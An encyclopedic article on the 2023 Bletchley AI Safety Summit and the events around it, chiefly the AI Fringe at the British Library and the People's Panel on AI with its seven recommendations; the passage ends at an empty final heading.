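# The AI Fringe, the People's Panel on AI and other events around the 2023 Bletchley summit

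## What the Bletchley summit covered and who was invited

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company executives and researchers from around the world discussed the risks of the most capable AI systems. Other organisations held events the same week, most of them in London. The AI Fringe (2023), a programme of public talks, ran alongside the summit, and a panel of 11 members of the public followed both. Campaign groups met separately to dispute the official agenda, which more than 100 signatories had protested against. Much of the disagreement goes back to the government's decisions in the months before about what the summit would discuss and who could come.

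### Frontier AI and the limits of the agenda

The summit's subject was frontier AI. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task at least as well as the best models of the day. Under this definition, a model stops counting as frontier AI once developers have built enough better ones. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs one task or a small set of them. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government published the week before the summit, gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples of frontier AI.

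The government set five objectives on 4 September:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. a process for continuing international cooperation, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint research, such as ways to evaluate what models can do and new standards for governing them;
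5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people everywhere put AI to good use.

The discussion paper also contained a diagram of the summit's scope, which included frontier AI and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The scope excluded low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier" foundation models, meaning broadly trained models less capable than the leading ones. These distinctions depended more on what a system could do than on where it was used. Software that ranks job applicants would ordinarily fall outside the scope because it is neither general-purpose nor dangerous in the sense the government meant.

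Within that scope, officials focused on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions of the people responsible for it. The same introduction describes AI safety more broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI in general, including psychological and economic harm to individuals.

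The UK government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. It did not deny that these issues mattered, but argued that existing processes handled them best, naming the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and each country's domestic policy. It said that repeating their work would waste the chance to discuss something new. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the other forums produce results. In Britain the domestic process was a white paper (a statement of policy proposals) on AI regulation, and when the summit opened the government had not yet published its response to the consultation on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a wider scope weeks before the summit.

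### Two days of roundtables

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, divided the first day into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what different groups should do about them. The conclusions in the table come from the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Subject | Chair | One of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
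| Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister | The newest models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its open release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but the evidence cannot rule it out for future ones |
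| Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Governments should involve a wide cross-section of citizens |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Company policies do not remove the need for regulation |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing risks need attention as well as emerging ones |
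| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Cooperation should narrow global inequalities |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | The burden of proving safety should stay with those who sell AI |

Existential risk, the subject of Teo's session, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Her group thought governments might even consider pausing some parts of frontier development.

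The summit did, then, cover present harms, the damage that people attribute to AI already in use. Schaake's roundtable had election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality on its agenda, and its members called the societal risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". But this was one of eight sessions, and its brief covered such harms only where frontier AI was the cause. The summaries are also a limited record. The government published them as chair of the summit after discussing the points with each roundtable's chair, and they do not show who argued for what.

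On the smaller second day, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met a select group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan reconvened ministers from other countries. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November cover three roundtables, on priorities for the next five years, next steps for cooperation, and where AI was already doing the most good. Disinformation came up again in the second, because many countries had elections due the following year and some ministers were worried about deepfakes.

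### The guest list

The government planned for around 100 participants, saying the summit could meet its objectives only through a small and focused discussion. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported posts by Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. He said that Bletchley Park is a small venue and that the organisers wanted something much tighter than the UN's COP climate conferences. Among companies, he wanted only those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this amounted to pulling up the drawbridge and said the point was to put those companies under proper scrutiny.

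On 31 October the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees named 120 governments and organisations besides the host:

- 46 from academia and civil society
- 40 from industry and related bodies
- 27 national governments, China and the United States among them
- 7 multilateral organisations, including the United Nations, UNESCO and the European Commission

About 150 people came in the end, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

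Academia and civil society look like the best-represented group, though the heading covers several kinds of organisation. Civil society usually means charities, campaign groups, trade unions and other bodies that are neither government nor business. Universities and research institutes make up much of the list, which also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that appears again under industry. Some of the organisations were known for their work on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Others, like the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, worked mainly on catastrophic risk. There was no trade union. The list names organisations and not people, so it doesn't show how many seats each side had.

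UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The invitations also went well beyond Clifford's criterion. Darktrace and Trail of Bits are security companies and Helsing makes defence software; none of them was building frontier models. There may have been good reasons to invite them, but if the organisers had places for firms like these, the size of the venue cannot fully explain why they had none for a union.

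### The consultation before the summit

People without an invitation had another route. The government and its partners arranged 24 events in the run-up to the summit, and ministers attended most of them. Four were official pre-summit events:

- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, went first on 11 October, on British strengths in AI safety.
- The British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, followed on 12 October with a session on AI for the public good.
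- The trade body techUK discussed opportunities, risks and the industry's own solutions on 17 October.
- The Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, looked at risks across scientific disciplines on 25 October.

Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution were also partners. The public could question Clifford online on 2 October and Donelan on 16 October.

Officials promised that the four workshops would "feed directly into the summit planning". That is hard to fully believe, because the government had set the objectives in September and published the programme on 16 October, before the techUK and Royal Society workshops took place. Those two workshops could still have informed ministers' briefings or discussions at the summit, but they are unlikely to have influenced the list of subjects.

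The UK government published its summary of the consultation, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the eve of the summit. It reports that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but added others that had little to do with frontier AI. They worried that deepfakes and disinformation could damage democracy, and that biased systems would lead to discrimination. They also raised jobs, particularly in the creative industries, where people feared losses even from AI that works safely. Some raised autonomous weapons. Others warned that complicated rules would favour the technology giants over small firms, or asked the government to deal with monopoly power directly.

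It is difficult to judge how much weight these points carry, and the UK government openly cautioned that the summary "should not be interpreted as a majority or consensus view". The summary could include a point because many people had made it or because one person had made it well. Participants did not have to give evidence, and the organisers never tested whether they agreed with one another. A reader therefore cannot tell whether only a handful of the hundreds who took part were worried about bias or nearly all of them were. The same caution applies to the "broad" agreement on frontier risks, which the government reported without a count.

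The British Academy, one of the hosts of the 12 October roundtable, published a note on it, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023). Scholars of the humanities and social sciences met privately with officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The scholars saw the summit as a chance for Britain to lead on responsible AI even if it could not lead on invention. But they warned that if the government emphasised "speculative, long-term risks", the public might conclude that nobody was dealing with the present ones and grow more fearful of the technology.

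They were thinking of genetically modified organisms, where poor public engagement had produced a backlash. To avoid another, they wanted ministers to start from people's daily needs, such as healthcare and work, and to ask which benefits the public would want, for example better social housing. They also pointed out that only a few companies can afford to train large language models, so regulators would have to plan for monopolies or near-monopolies, many of them based abroad. They thought a single set of rules would not work because AI affects each sector differently.

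Two of the official partners also put on public events outside the consultation. The British Academy took part in the AI Fringe. The Royal Society held a free panel, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), on the evening of 25 October, the same day as its official workshop. It described the panel as independent of the government. The advertised speakers included people from Human Rights Watch and the union Unite, neither of which was on the Bletchley guest list.

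### The declaration, the institute and later summits

The summit's main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on the first day, as UK ministers announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and commits its signatories to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but it sets no binding rules. It describes fairness, privacy and bias as "critically important", but the agenda for action at the end is about frontier AI. New Zealand, which was on the guest list, joined only in October 2024.

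The chair's summary of the whole summit went somewhat further on present harms. The UK government wrote that participants wanted governments to tackle these harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The summit also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as participants. It does not list China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before. Britain contributed the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test advanced models and study their risks. In 2023 the government described those risks as ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

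That description changed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He told Parliament that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He said other parts of his department would handle bias. The institute remains a directorate of that department.

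The delegates also agreed that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host a full one a year after Bletchley. The next meetings were in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, according to the Swiss government, and India hosted the one after that in 2026. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

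## The AI Fringe: organisers, programme and published views

The AI Fringe was the largest event outside the summit and was open to the public. It ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, mostly at the British Library in London. Its organisers wanted it to complement the summit but ran it independently. Lucy Smith's *AI Fringe* (2023) links to recordings of all five days. OpenUK's *Striking the balance* advertised free entry to a session on open-source AI.

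### Who ran it and who paid

Milltown Partners, a communications and public policy consultancy, organised the Fringe. The firm also publishes research, such as reports on how venture capitalists communicate and on changing conditions for technology companies. Gina Neff, executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, spoke at the Fringe and wrote about it throughout the week. In *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), she described Aidan Peppin of Milltown as "one of the forces behind" the Fringe.

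It is unclear who first had the idea for the AI Fringe. In *The first AI Fringe* (2023), the London AI company Faculty called itself a founding partner, and its cofounder Angie Ma spoke of "our ambition" for the event, so the company was probably involved early.

The funding is harder to trace. Faculty called itself a "proud sponsor" of the Fringe in an invitation to a cocktail party that week. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper that the AI Fringe published in early 2024, lists 24 partners but doesn't specify whether they gave money, staff time or only their names. It gives no budget or attendance figures, so readers can't tell from it how much of the cost technology companies paid.

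The partners fall roughly into three groups:

- **Business:** Accenture, Barclays, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Workday, the investor Phoenix Court, the design studio Bureau Bureau, and two bodies that represent companies, techUK and the Startup Coalition
- **Civil society:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Colorintech, the Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, the Open Data Institute and the Partnership on AI
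- **Academia and standards:** the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the British Standards Institution, the Royal Academy of Engineering and Responsible AI UK, a national research programme

Half of the partners came from business. The partners' views of the summit differed. Ma thought the government was right to concentrate on the newest AI, and wanted the Fringe to include people the summit had no room for. The Institute for the Future of Work, a charity that studies how technology changes jobs, was openly impatient with Bletchley's interest in "god-like" AI.

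### Five days at the British Library

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the Fringe on Monday. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she promoted £100 million for AI in healthcare and said that some of AI's risks were already causing harm, while others might never happen. She considered doing nothing the greatest risk. She called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" if wider society was to have a voice, though her department had published the summit's programme two weeks earlier.

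After a discussion on AI and society, a panel addressed the hype around the technology. According to Faculty's *AI safety and future of work* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz predicted that the company whose use of AI was completely trustworthy would win the race. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, argued for progress "at the right pace", and Shaheen Sayed of Accenture wanted government and business to work together on regulation.

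Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* lists the week's sessions, including Monday's keynote by the Labour MP Harriet Harman on "designing for the margins". Harman also joined a panel on how to stop AI from widening social gaps. Another panellist, Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, described her difficulty in getting into Britain. Neff recalled that Bonyo asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. People in that position could listen to the recordings but could not take part. Later that day Responsible AI UK discussed its consultations around the country and warned that debates on AI could ignore the concerns of regional economies.

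Tuesday's sessions were about what AI safety means. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, gave a keynote on the subject. A panel then discussed what AI could learn from older systems of safety governance, and considered many kinds of risk besides the most extreme. AI Standards Hub's *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* describes another panel, which discussed standards for AI in general and frontier AI in particular. In a conversation with Chloe Smith, a former technology secretary, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said that frontier models were not conscious and would not become so. He wanted schools to teach a new kind of "digital civics".

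Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke the same day on why the conversation was necessary. In his best-known remarks of that week, he compared the alarm over AI to earlier "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle, and recalled forecasts that self-driving vehicles would have replaced truck drivers by then (Hogg, 2023). Hogg places these remarks at "an event in London", which may have been the Fringe.

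On Wednesday, while delegates met at Bletchley, the Fringe covered biotechnology, climate and the creative industries. Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, spoke about consumers and competition. A panel discussed meaningful public involvement in governing AI, as did Marietje Schaake's roundtable at the summit that day. The programme returned to the creative industries on Friday, when Lara Carmona of Creative UK chaired a discussion on protecting creators, as Bergson reported in *AI & Creativity*.

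Thursday was about work, law and democracy. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* lists Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, among the speakers on work. Wong said people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Paul Dongha of Lloyds Banking Group, on a panel about skills, said he spent a lot of time reassuring staff who worked with data that they were not about to lose their jobs.

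Other sessions covered elections and misinformation, and bias and the law. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO gave a keynote on democratic institutions. Officials from four regulators (for competition, communications, finance and data protection) explained how they coordinated their work on AI through a joint forum, the DRCF. They also discussed a planned AI and Digital Hub, according to DRCF (2023).

The closing panels on Friday included people who had been at Bletchley. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, appeared with Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Bennett and Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, who had both attended the summit. Ibrahim was pleased that the week had included so many different voices. Bennett agreed, but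 wanted the declarations turned into "hard legislation and laws", and doubted good intentions would be enough without the capacity to carry them out. The People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public who had followed the week's events, also gave its verdict.

### The Shard and Queen Mary University

Two partners held events elsewhere in London that covered present harms in more depth. On 1 November the Institute for the Future of Work held a conference at Warwick Business School's London campus, on the 17th floor of the Shard. The conference agenda, *Making the Future Work*, accepted that the risks of very advanced AI were real but argued that software was already changing work, for example through algorithmic management, where a program assigns or monitors people's tasks.

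Trade unions that were not represented at the Bletchley summit took part in the AI Fringe. Andrew Pakes of Prospect and Luke Elgar of the Communication Workers Union spoke about involving workers and local communities in the design of AI. Naomi Pohl of the Musicians' Union discussed the creative industries with an actor and a barrister, and an intensive care nurse spoke on the health panel.

The day drew on research by James Hayton, a professor at Warwick, and his team into why British firms adopt AI and robots and how this affects jobs. According to Warwick Business School, he said that firms of all sizes were automating fast and that the outcome was still undecided. He worried that regions with poor technology and training would fall further behind, and wanted policy to favour automation that helps workers over automation that replaces them.

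Anna Thomas, the institute's director, reported a sell-out audience. Her colleague Abigail Gilbert said the institute had pushed workplace risks "right up the Summit agenda". Gilbert's claim is difficult to confirm. Delegates may well have talked about jobs, but none of the eight roundtables on the summit's first day was about work.

On 2 November Queen Mary University of London hosted a day on fairness in AI governance with the Alan Turing Institute, a parliamentary group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre. The Big Innovation Centre's *AI at a Turning Point* announced it as a livestreamed AI Fringe event. The university reported that Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights, said AI summits had "literally pushed to the fringes" the needs of children. She mentioned policing tools, the allocation of benefits and the use of children's pictures to make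 abuse material.

David Leslie of Queen Mary and the Turing Institute added that designers paid too little attention to children's ages. Ramos, who also spoke that day, said that a few places held most of the computing power, skills and energy, which led to unequal results. Angeline Wairegi of Strathmore University in Kenya warned that existing practices would entrench such inequalities. The day also produced eight workbooks to update the official guidance on AI ethics for the British public sector.

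### What the three sectors wanted

*Perspectives from the AI Fringe* was an attempt to turn the week into advice for policymakers. Each sector wrote its own section, and another covered the People's Panel.

Responsible AI UK worked on the academic section with the Turing Institute and leading academics, drawing on Fringe talks, roundtables, interviews and written contributions. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society section from the views of six organisations, including itself. Faculty edited the industry section, using discussions among industry partners and what people said at the Fringe. The industry section names no contributing companies, so readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind, for example, agreed with any of it. According to the foreword, each section summarises the consensus within its group, so sharper views may have been edited out.

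| | Academia | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Laws for particular uses, such as policing; standards for data | New legislation to give regulators powers over AI | Rules for each context, developed with companies |
| Skills | Training for people who use AI in their jobs | Education for marginalised groups; a say for workers | Visas for skilled staff; retraining; AI literacy |
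| Adoption | Tests of who benefits and who bears the costs | Compulsory transparency, above all in public services | Computing power and open public datasets |

All three sectors wanted more people to understand AI, but for different reasons. The academics drew on the argument of Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, that well-meaning users can misuse AI if they do not understand it. For example, a police officer who mistakes a statistical estimate for a fact may make a decision that does not meet the legal tests. The academics therefore suggested writing training into regulation. Industry, by contrast, hoped that if people could judge the risks for themselves, the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" rules. That approach works better for someone choosing a chatbot than for someone whose employer or local police force has chosen the system.

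Civil society emphasised the workplace more, asking for a bill on employment and algorithmic systems and for employers to consult workers and their representatives as AI spread.

On adoption, the academics took up three questions that Jack Stilgoe of University College London would ask of any AI technology: who benefits, who bears the burdens and whether society can reverse it. Civil society thought people would use AI only if they trusted it, and wanted steady funding for groups that represent people harmed by AI. Industry wanted cheaper computing for start-ups. It also asked the government to prepare open training data from bodies such as the NHS and the BBC, provided the data and its value stayed in Britain.

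### Legislation or rules for each context

The clearest disagreement was over how to regulate. Civil society groups wanted an Act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, and would put legal duties on those who develop, deploy or use AI. The groups argued that voluntary codes like those at the summit do not make companies put safety first. They said the evidence for this was strong but cited none. They did cite surveys showing strong public support for regulation, but these don't show that a law would work.

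Industry wanted "context-specific, risk-based, outcomes-focused" rules, developed by regulators in close partnership with companies. It supported the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, so long as they had enough money, skill and authority. It argued that firms trade with one another because they know what the law expects of everyone, that clear rules would encourage them to invest, and that badly drawn ones could stifle innovation. The argument is plausible, but industry gave no evidence for it.

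The two positions partly overlap. Industry wanted regulators to take the lead, rather than companies regulating themselves, and it wanted people affected by AI decisions to have a right to redress. Legislation is also compatible with rules for each context, because an Act could give each regulator powers within its own field. Regulators might need an Act to get the authority that industry wanted them to have. Oswald's proposals for policing combined legislation with rules for a specific context, through a law with a defined list of permitted uses and a body to oversee them. It was harder to reconcile the two sides on who should help write the rules. Industry wanted companies to help, while civil society wanted a role for the public, including people with experience of algorithmic harm.

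The groups also differed over the new AI Safety Institute. Civil society groups thought the institute's focus on advanced AI was too narrow, because it left out systems that already gave the public advice on tax and pensions. They feared that the institute would test models such as GPT-4 only in the laboratory and miss risks that arise in hospitals or on social media.

This argument also rests on context, and it is a good one, but civil society reached a different conclusion than industry did. If risk depends on where people use a system, someone has to examine the system there. The groups did not discuss a drawback, which is that a public body with a limited number of specialists would have less time for the most capable models, which few others in government could test. Industry's section does not mention the institute's remit. The government later moved away from the groups' position when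 it renamed the body in 2025 and stressed security.

### Company influence

Companies may have had too much influence on the Fringe. A consultancy ran it, half of the partners came from business, and executives from several partners appeared on stage. Neff described a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters after Tuesday's sessions, where Donelan and the Google executive James Manyika gave speeches. Small civil society groups could not easily host a minister at a similar event.

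But the non-profit partners also had prominent places. Bennett gave a keynote and returned for the closing session, and the Institute for the Future of Work led the sessions on jobs. The paper's editorial team consisted of two civil society organisations, a research programme, Faculty and Milltown. Its civil society section included a call for binding duties on AI companies, which is some evidence that the business partners had no veto. The talks are online, so anyone can check what speakers said.

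No named critic of Milltown's role has been found. Neither Neff nor Connected by Data complained about it, but both took part in the Fringe and may have been inclined to view the event favourably. The companies clearly gained a platform and access to ministers. Judging whether they also influenced the choice of subjects would require knowing who paid and who selected the speakers.

### The Fringe since 2023

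The Fringe has continued alongside the later summits, at first on a much smaller scale. AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024) reported a half-day event on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, with one panel on progress in AI safety and another on developing and deploying AI. Neff sat on the second panel, at the British Library. According to Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024), she regretted the lack of civil society voices and Global South issues at Bletchley, and warned against giving too much power to a handful of American companies.

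In February 2025 the Fringe held events in London and Paris during the Paris summit. In London, techUK's *What do we expect from the France AI Action Summit* (2025) announced panels at the British Library and an online briefing beforehand with the government's technology department. The Institute for the Future of Work again led a session on AI in the workplace. In Paris, the law firm Clifford Chance and the Fringe held a discussion on trustworthy AI. The invitation, Clifford Chance's *2025*, described it as an officially accredited side event of the summit and listed 25 other supporters of the Fringe, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Open Data Institute. The Fringe kept its mix of partners, but it now had a formal link to a summit, which it had avoided in 2023.

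The 2026 event followed the India AI Impact Summit, which techUK dated to 16–20 February. techUK (2026) reported complaints that company executives there had met on an equal footing with governments, while civil society and labour representatives had no equivalent platform. Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* invited people to a panel and drinks in London, where speakers from civil society, industry, academia and the UK government would describe what they had seen in India. Guests had to register to learn the address. The invitation offered them a chance to meet "fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy and practice", whereas the 2023 Fringe had aimed to bring in people usually left out of such discussions.

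## The People's Panel on AI: selection, deliberation and recommendations

The People's Panel on AI was the most direct attempt to bring outsiders into the 2023 Fringe. It was a deliberative panel, a small group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it with help from facilitators and make recommendations. Eleven members of the public spent four days following the Fringe and the summit, then presented seven recommendations to people from government, industry, universities and charities.

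### Who organised the panel and why

Connected by Data convened the panel. Jeni Tennison set up this small non-profit company in 2022 to campaign for communities to have more say in decisions about data and AI. The research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions. In *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), it described its job as helping members follow the Fringe "meaningfully and with confidence".

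The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with contributions from two Cambridge programmes, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, according to Connected by Data (2024). The advisory group included Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners, so the firm behind the Fringe was advising a panel that would judge the event, though the panel still criticised the week.

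The organisers thought the public was missing from the official discussions. In its summary of the consultation before the summit, the government had warned that public scepticism and fear were holding back the use of AI. Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, objected in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) that officials had held few, if any, direct discussions with the public about these concerns, and seemed to think publicity about AI's benefits would resolve them. His objection is mostly fair, because the two online question sessions before the summit gave officials little chance to learn why people distrust AI.

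Connected by Data also wanted to show that public deliberation could keep pace with AI. The project went from design to delivery in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitators, had worried that this was too fast, but said afterwards that they had kept to all their principles. She began trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work.

### Choosing the members

Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group reflects the population on chosen characteristics. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in this, sent details of the panel to people who had signed up as potential participants. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that more than 490 expressed an interest. The foundation then drew 12 of them at random within categories.

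Tennison and Davies's *Let's give people power over AI* lists those categories as age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, urban or rural location, and the level of deprivation where people lived. The people selected were evenly split between men and women, aged between 22 and 70, and all from England. Some could confidently explain how AI works and others had never thought about it. The panel included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

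All 12 met on Zoom on 25 October, but the final list of members has only 11 names. Davies's bulletins do not explain the difference.

The lottery could only choose among people who had joined a list and then replied to an invitation. Its categories included familiarity with AI but not attitude to it, which may matter. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* reports that Anna Beckett, an associate of the organisation who evaluates such exercises, said in 2025 that recent ones had attracted few AI sceptics, who either stayed away or dropped out.

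### Four days in London

On Tuesday 31 October the members began with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and social media. They heard Nick Clegg and Nigel Shadbolt at the British Library, and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation joined them for an hour of reflection at the end of the day.

On Wednesday, panel members tried ChatGPT. A screenshot in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) shows it answering that the prime minister was Boris Johnson as of January 2022. They then visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, where the Kavli Centre (KCESP) arranged timed conversations with scientists about AI in health, work and creativity. At a Fringe session on public involvement, the panel asked whether the discussion should start from "what is good for society" rather than from technology. That evening, members wrote their own starting questions, including how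 they wanted to work and travel and whether people still needed schools.

On Thursday they watched recordings of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions. They also questioned four experts on who should govern AI: Katie Arthur of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Martin Tisné of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) also contains a "postcard" that the members wrote from an imagined 2028 in which AI was going well. They hoped for education tailored to each pupil, a more efficient health service, less screen time and more independence for people with limited mobility.

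They spent Friday morning on the recommendations and presented them at 13:30 at Friends House in Euston.

### Seven recommendations

Davies gives the list in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Most of the reasoning is in the panel's chapter of the AI Fringe paper, which Connected by Data edited.

1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the Global South included. Members wanted rules at both global and national level, with penalties for breaking them.
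2. A British system of governance with citizens at its centre. Roundtables of researchers, ethicists, companies and civil society would supply the evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions. One member did not want to leave these to ministers or AI experts, who needed to meet in the middle: "the middle is us: citizens".
3. Better awareness of AI at school, at home, at work and in the community, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as the opportunities. A member who wanted children to learn to tell what is real also asked where the money for teachers would come from.
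4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training for everyone who needs it. Employers could contribute to a dedicated tax fund for this. Members expected AI to remove some jobs and change others, and wanted people to have an equal chance of moving into new work.
5. A continuing national conversation, in which the panel itself would carry on. Members pointed out that the state already trusts citizens with life-changing decisions when they sit on juries.
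6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs. The panel did not want industry's priorities alone to decide how people used it.
7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The training fund and the flight recorder are the most concrete of these, but the panel suggested no rate for employers' contributions and did not say whether firms that replace staff with AI should pay more. It is also unclear who would make the final decision in the British system if citizens and ministers disagreed.

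The comparison with juries is only partly convincing. Juries show that ordinary people can deal with difficult evidence, but a jury decides one case under existing law, after two sides have tested the evidence. A panel on AI policy has to weigh benefits and harms for millions of people, and nobody cross-examined the speakers at the Fringe.

### The flight recorder

The panel wanted AI models to have something like an aircraft's flight recorders, which store flight data and cockpit sound so that investigators can work out what caused an accident. This would let companies protect their intellectual property while others could still learn from failures. The week's talks may have prompted the idea, since members were glad to hear comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power.

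The two versions of the proposal differ on who could see the record. In the list the panel presented, companies' property was protected, but the record could be "shared openly when things go wrong". The later chapter of the AI Fringe paper described the recorder as a tamper-proof trail of private activity that investigators and inquiries could see when that was in the public interest. The later version is closer to aviation, where investigators publish their findings but generally keep cockpit recordings confidential. It would also be safer for users, because the record of a chatbot could include people's questions about their health.

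The panel did not define what the device would record. For software that ranks job applicants, a useful record might contain the application, the version of the model, the score and any decision by a manager to overrule it. But an investigator trying to find out why the scores were biased might also need the training data and the developer's test results, which companies most want to protect. The panel also did not say who would keep the record, for how long, or who would decide that something had gone wrong.

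This last gap is the most serious. Everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed, but an applicant rejected by biased software may never find out that bias was involved. If the record can be opened only after someone has shown harm, the applicant cannot use it to show harm. Routine inspections by a regulator would avoid this problem. The panel had one morning to write its recommendations and offered the recorder only as an example of transparency, so it would be unfair to expect a full design.

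### Red lines and the verdict on the week

The panel also set limits on what AI should do, which Davies summarised in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, drawing on the facilitators' findings. AI should not increase inequality or division, profile people in ways that undermine equality, or abuse personal data. It should also not replace human contact where such contact is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors. The rule about courts is clear enough to put into law, but the others depend on someone deciding what counts as abuse, or what is best for society.

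Members asked why Britain was not developing stronger binding rules when the European Union was. Their view was closer to that of the civil society groups at the Fringe, who wanted an Act of Parliament, than to industry's.

On the Friday morning the panel assessed how well the Fringe and the summit had represented the public's concerns. It was pleased with the attention to creative work, education, jobs and elections, and with the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that safety mattered. It also liked hearing that not everyone thought AI was a good idea. It wanted more on climate change, current harms (particularly from social media), the power of technologists and the role of citizens.

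The panel was concerned about present harms, but some of its concerns overlapped with the summit's agenda. It asked for practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, which was close to the government's own concern with misuse. None of the panel's seven recommendations addressed this directly.

### From fear towards hope

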